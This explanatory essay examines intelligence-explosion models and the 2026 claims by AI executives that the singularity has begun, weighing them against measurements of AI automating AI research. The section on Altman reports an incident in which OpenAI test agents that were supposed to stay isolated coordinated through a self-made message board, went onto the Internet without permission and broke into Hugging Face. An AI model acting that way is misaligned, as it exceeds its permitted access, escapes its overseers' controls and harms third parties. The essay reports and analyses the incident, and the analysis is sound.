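On its own, each technology's percentage growth would slow, because being 1% more advanced speeds up its improvements by only 0.8%. But if both are 1% more advanced, improvements in each arrive 1.1% faster. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, and percentage growth accelerates when that eigenvalue is above 1. If software didn't help chip research at all, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.8, because the two technologies would no longer reinforce each other.

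Two technologies that each fall short alone accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls. In the example, the cross-effects multiply to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) and the shortfalls to 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). The same reasoning applies to companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that if AI developers share their improvements, the industry can amplify its own progress even when no single developer can. This favours Hanson's picture of a takeoff spread over many projects, though it doesn't rule out a takeoff by a lone project.

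The network also contains an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Davidson and colleagues find that whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's current share of income, how quickly research in each technology runs into diminishing returns, and what share of tasks AI has taken over. They report these results:

- If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, 13% is enough for explosive growth.
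- Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate.
- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in ordinary production, which fits the high r for chips.
- If AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, one simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends heavily on an assumption the economists point out, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Under that assumption, if all tasks count equally, a thousandfold increase in the work done on 13% of them raises output about 2.5 times, even though people do no more of the other 87%. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, like the steps in treating a patient, the same increase barely raises output.

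Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the bottleneck keeps moving to tasks that AI is about to learn. This is a sensible answer, but it replaces a threshold of 13% with a comparison between two speeds, and nobody has good data on either. They also note that if the loops are only slightly stronger than necessary, growth could take many decades to explode. The six-year result leaves the bottlenecks out, so it shows what the loops could do in favourable conditions and isn't much use as a forecast.

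### Ord on the time each round takes

In these equations, each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that real improvements come in rounds. A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

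A simple case shows how much the timing of gains matters. Let A start at 1 and grow at a rate of A² per round, which is hyperbolic growth. If the gains arrive continuously, A becomes infinite after exactly one round. If they arrive only at the end of each round, A has merely doubled by then. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after the sixth round, more than 10 trillion. This growth is far faster than any exponential, but A remains finite after any number of rounds.

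Ord proves that A reaches infinity on a finite date only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in the series based on Solomonoff's reasoning, a gain of just 1 per round is enough. If the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time has no limit, and even enormous gains won't produce a singularity. A singularity therefore depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. The doubling time of A can be misleading, because it can shrink towards zero while every round still takes six months.

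Even a continuous model can avoid infinity while growing faster than an exponential, like the double exponentials that Sandberg discusses. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A·log A

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. The percentage growth rate then rises by the same amount with every doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the nth takes roughly 12/n months. Ten doublings take about 35 months, a hundred take 62 and a thousand take 90. The total time has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every date. If the nth doubling took 12/n² months instead, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. Kurzweil preferred the A·log A form in 2003 because it avoids infinity.

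In the continuous models, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity. If rounds have a minimum length, it becomes the normal result whenever the gain per round rises faster than A. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A company can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these rewrites can achieve only so much before the company needs a new model, which takes months, or better chip-making machines, which could take decades.

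He therefore considers it plausible that growth will go through several stages. AI research first grows at its present exponential rate. As machines take over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it eventually levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

Ord's argument also weakens the test based on r. (He uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β, but both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β.) Whether A ever becomes infinite depends on its whole future path, so no measurement over a few years can settle it. If A grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would stay finite at every date, even though those first months would look like the start of a singularity. Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.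 He suggests that AI companies also report how long their rounds take.

Growth that stays finite could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### Cunningham and colleagues on the present loop

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors ask whether AI progress in 2026 could keep accelerating by itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs doesn't grow. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

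They also expect "growth spurts", which stop when the easy improvements run out. If training a model uses equal amounts of computing for two processes, and AI can improve only one of them, making that one a hundred times as efficient makes the whole slightly less than twice as efficient. An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of AI research, without improving nearly as much at the rest of the economy's work.

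Their central calculation follows one trip round the loop. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort improves the software. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate from the past relationship between computing and scores that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r equals 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

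The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

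Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and covers only part of research. If the true figure is twofold, the gain per point is about 4%. A lower figure probably wouldn't change their conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration.

This conclusion is less certain in the other direction, because the threshold depends on r. The loop needs about 13% per point if r is 1.2, but only about 7% if r is 2.1, as the fastest estimate of software progress implies. In that case, 9% would be enough. For the loop to be self-sustaining now, both the engineers' impressions and the highest estimate of software progress would have to be roughly right, which is unlikely, though the data don't exclude it.

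The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first 8 of the 16 points made research 1.3 times as productive and the last 8 provided the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent points would be worth about 14% each, just below the threshold. This split is invented, since nobody has published the real one. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be getting stronger and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

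They ask AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for their own research, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found almost no public data on spending to run AI for research.

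## 2025 to 2026: claims that the singularity has begun, and the measurements

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that AI could not yet sustain an acceleration by itself. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived. By October, leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made similar announcements. They meant different things by the word, and some used it in more than one sense.

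### Altman's smooth curve

Altman had already made the claim in June 2025, in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that people were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He expected it to feel undramatic because people soon get used to each new wonder. In the 2030s, they would still love their families and swim in lakes, though intelligence and energy would be "wildly abundant". Progress looks vertical when looking ahead and flat when looking back, he wrote, but "it's one smooth curve".

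This is a good description of exponential growth, which is a problem for the claim that takeoff has started. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, as Kelly argued against Kurzweil's idea of a "knee" in the curve, so Altman could have written the same sentence in 1995. The event horizon metaphor doesn't fit either, because it stands for the limit of what people can foresee, and much of the essay describes life beyond that limit.

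Altman's better argument is that researchers were using AI to build better AI, a feedback loop he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". That claim would be false if AI did not speed up AI research, or sped it up no more than earlier tools had. His only evidence in 2025 was that scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive.

Altman also predicted in the essay that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that could do real-world tasks. The first forecast seems to have come true, at least in mathematics. OpenAI says its Astra model solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. But new insights from a machine don't show that overall progress has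 sped up.

On the podcast Altman was blunter, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual transformation with Kurzweil's supposedly unmistakable break. This misrepresents Kurzweil, who denied there would be any rupture. Altman's essay is quite close to Kurzweil's view, and even includes a slow "merge" of people and machines.

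The podcast appeared soon after an incident that had alarmed many people. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the agents set up a message board, got onto the Internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself running, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. The incident is worrying evidence about control but very weak evidence about the pace of progress, because a system can escape from a test without being able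 to design a better system.

### Musk's point of no return

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, "similar to an event horizon". The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported the remark and also that xAI had closed a $20 billion funding round. According to LaPresse, Musk meant the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence.

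Later that month, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than the next (The Star, *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, 2026). He had already said the singularity was here, yet by this forecast the event that defined it, AI surpassing any human, could be almost two years away. The forecast is easy to test. It will be wrong if people can still outdo every AI system at some important kind of thinking at the end of 2027.

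The claim that we have passed a point of no return is much harder to check. A traveller who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon. If the metaphor holds, nobody could tell from daily life whether Musk was right, and the claim would fail only if people stopped or reversed AI development.

Musk's record of predictions is also poor. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, points out that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't appear. The site sees Tesla's falling sales and profits as a motive for such claims. In February 2026, Musk called a new social network where AI agents talk to one another the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). A month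 earlier, he had said people were already in the singularity.

### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer show in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that he had debated the line beforehand, and explained afterwards that by the singularity he means "the era that we're in". The claim can't be false on that definition, but "foothills" also implies something more definite, that a much steeper climb lies ahead. His reasons were that AI agents had become useful, AI coding had started to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

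A month later Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that people would recognise the foothills "ten years from now". He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford GSB, 2026). If that revolution took about a century, AGI's effects would take about a decade. His claim could therefore be checked in the late 2030s, by when the economy should look very different if AGI arrived soon. His declaration is the most cautious of these, but he made it at the end of a two-hour sales presentation.

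### Clark at the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026 that "this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun", and then, "The singularity is here." According to Asianet Newsable, he meant a version of Good's feedback loop that includes all of science, in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support better AI. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which follows a Reuters dispatch, instead describes a singularity in which AI development outpaces human control. That could happen without the feedback loop.

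Clark also presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from about $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43% growth, or about 9.4% a year if it takes four years. No large rich country has grown that fast for decades, but the rate is less than half the 20% a year that Nordhaus counted as a singularity. At 9.4% a year, output would take almost eight years to double, compared with four years in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. If the $44 trillion includes inflation, real growth would be lower still.

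The IMF expects far less. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said before the meetings that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if governments handle it well, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and that the company planned to list its shares in November. Telling finance officials that the singularity has begun is good publicity for such a company, but Clark also called at the meetings for common rules and ways to slow AI down, which could cost Anthropic money.

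He forecasts that science as a whole will speed up "in the coming years". If new drugs and materials are arriving no faster by the early 2030s, he will have been wrong. He also claims to have convincing evidence already, and people can examine that claim now.

### Marcus asks what they mean

Before Clark's lecture, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, had complained that none of the executives defined the word. He therefore tried several definitions himself in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. The age of abundance that Musk promises hasn't come. People can still switch the systems off. Nobody has merged with AI in Kurzweil's sense, and no machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires. Marcus also has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that lists ten things an AI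 as good as the best people should be able to do. By his own count, which isn't neutral because he has a stake in the bet, current systems could do at most two.

He is right that none of these thresholds has been reached, but he doesn't examine the executives' best argument, which is that AI has started to speed up AI research. He cites companies that are hiring again after expecting AI to replace staff. This shows that AI has disappointed some employers, but it doesn't show whether AI helps the few thousand people who build it. He prefers Hassabis's "foothills" as the safer claim.

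### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's supporters most often quote the share of the company's code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues note that this share rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It covers only code that Anthropic approved for use, so discarded attempts don't inflate it. But it doesn't show how long people spent specifying and checking the code, or how much of it they would otherwise have written themselves.

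In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, which rates pieces of its AI research and development by how much of the work its AI model, Claude, did. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it needs only high-level human supervision to complete it. By this measure Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, though Chan and colleagues date the lower figure to March. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If the models tend to overrate Claude's part, the true share is lower. Nobody outside the company has the records needed to check.

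OpenAI instead set itself the milestone of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had done so, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had still stepped in on over half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time, but it can't yet run a research programme.

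The companies reported all these figures themselves and chose what to count. A high number attracts investors and staff, though it can also attract regulators. The definitions differ too much to compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's intern.

Public tests help somewhat here. Clark's May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* collects results on skills that AI researchers need.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
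|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

The last row is Anthropic's own test, in which a person needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. In another test, AI systems gave small models extra training to improve their scores. The models trained by the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while those trained by human experts scored 51%.

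These are large gains in a short time, but the tests suit machines. A computer can check at once whether a program runs faster, and an AI system can try thousands of variations, but checking whether a question is worth asking isn't so easy. Chan and colleagues add that success on such tests doesn't always make people more productive at real work, and that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

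### From share of work to speed

The singularity depends on how fast AI improves, and the share of work that AI does is only an indirect guide to that. If the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also helped people do the other 74% 1.5 times as fast, research overall would go about twice as fast.

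Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is consistent with its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in their own productivity. If engineering is half of research and goes four times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. The engineers' enthusiasm could therefore be justified, and the steady rise of the capability index could also be accurate.

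Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, was more sceptical in an essay that month, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* On his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. If so, OpenAI's models had improved much more at exams than at the research AI would have to do to improve itself. This is one person's interpretation of one company's data, but performance on real research tasks is the right thing to measure.

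The most direct outside test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the two papers judged the results and rejected both. The sample was only two papers, and the judges' own answers to the same questions may have influenced them. Still, the study tested the complete job of answering an open question, which most benchmarks break into pieces.

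Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. They point out that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

Clark thinks AI may not need brilliant ideas, because he sees AI research as mostly engineering, in which people make a system larger, fix what breaks and make it larger again. He quotes Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. He also grants that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas. In one project, mathematicians used an AI system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting.

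His argument is plausible for the kind of progress AI has made so far. But each larger system needs more computing power, so an AI that did only the engineering would still have to wait for new data centres. To progress much faster than the supply of chips grows, it would need ideas that get more out of the same chips. In May, Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that AI research could proceed without any people by the end of 2028, and said he didn't expect it in 2026.

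### What researchers say

In 2017 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked respondents to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About 29% of those who answered thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. AI could barely write a working program then, so the survey is mainly useful as a record of opinion before the evidence changed.

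Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Sixteen doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of computing power, so at least 11 of those who named the risk also had these doubts. They may have thought an explosion unlikely but too dangerous to ignore, or expected automated research to be harmful even at a moderate pace.

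These numbers can't be generalized to the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people, and found many of them by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" or through contacts in AI safety. People who had never thought about the subject would probably have declined. Field and colleagues say they make no claim about a consensus. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories for their charts.

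In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One researcher who had left such a company said this was because people in the laboratories had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics answered that companies have to impress investors. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group therefore has reasons to lean towards its own view, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research systems for themselves.

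Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Kirgis and colleagues' result a year later fits this.

### A joint paper, and the arithmetic behind it

The most prominent statement of expert opinion is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Clark and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think one is possible and want governments to prepare, but they say that productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold".

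The paper cites tentative extrapolations of METR's time horizons in which AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The result depends strongly on the doubling time. If the time horizon starts at about 12 hours, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and doubles every three months, it reaches almost four years of full-time work by June 2028. Doubling every four months gives about nine months of work, and the older rate of every seven months gives only five weeks. These figures are not from the paper. The forecast holds under a moderate slowdown but not under a return to the older rate, and it assumes a success rate of only 50%.

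Chan and colleagues also estimate that an automated workforce could do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. A system working on AI research produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, and dividing the first number by the second gives the 20 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones, and it leaves out the computing they would need for experiments.

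They base the pace of an explosion on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to research effort. The central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, above the critical value of 1, though the uncertainty range for two of the areas extends below 1. With average values and AI doing all the research, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

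Those averages include a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually put λ at 1 or less. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. An r slightly below 1 would make a much bigger difference, because progress would then slow down.

Training time is a larger obstacle. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but the longest training runs currently last three months or more. From the third doubling on, companies would therefore have to improve their models without training new ones from scratch, or learn to train them much faster. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go. In their example, training time starts to matter within eight months. It sets the kind of minimum length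 for each round that Ord thought would keep growth finite.

Clark signed this paper in September and told the IMF in October that the singularity was here. The two statements are compatible only if by "singularity" he means something weaker than an intelligence explosion, such as the first signs of a feedback loop that can't yet sustain itself. Altman's chief scientist signed the same paper two months after Altman said that "this is the moment".
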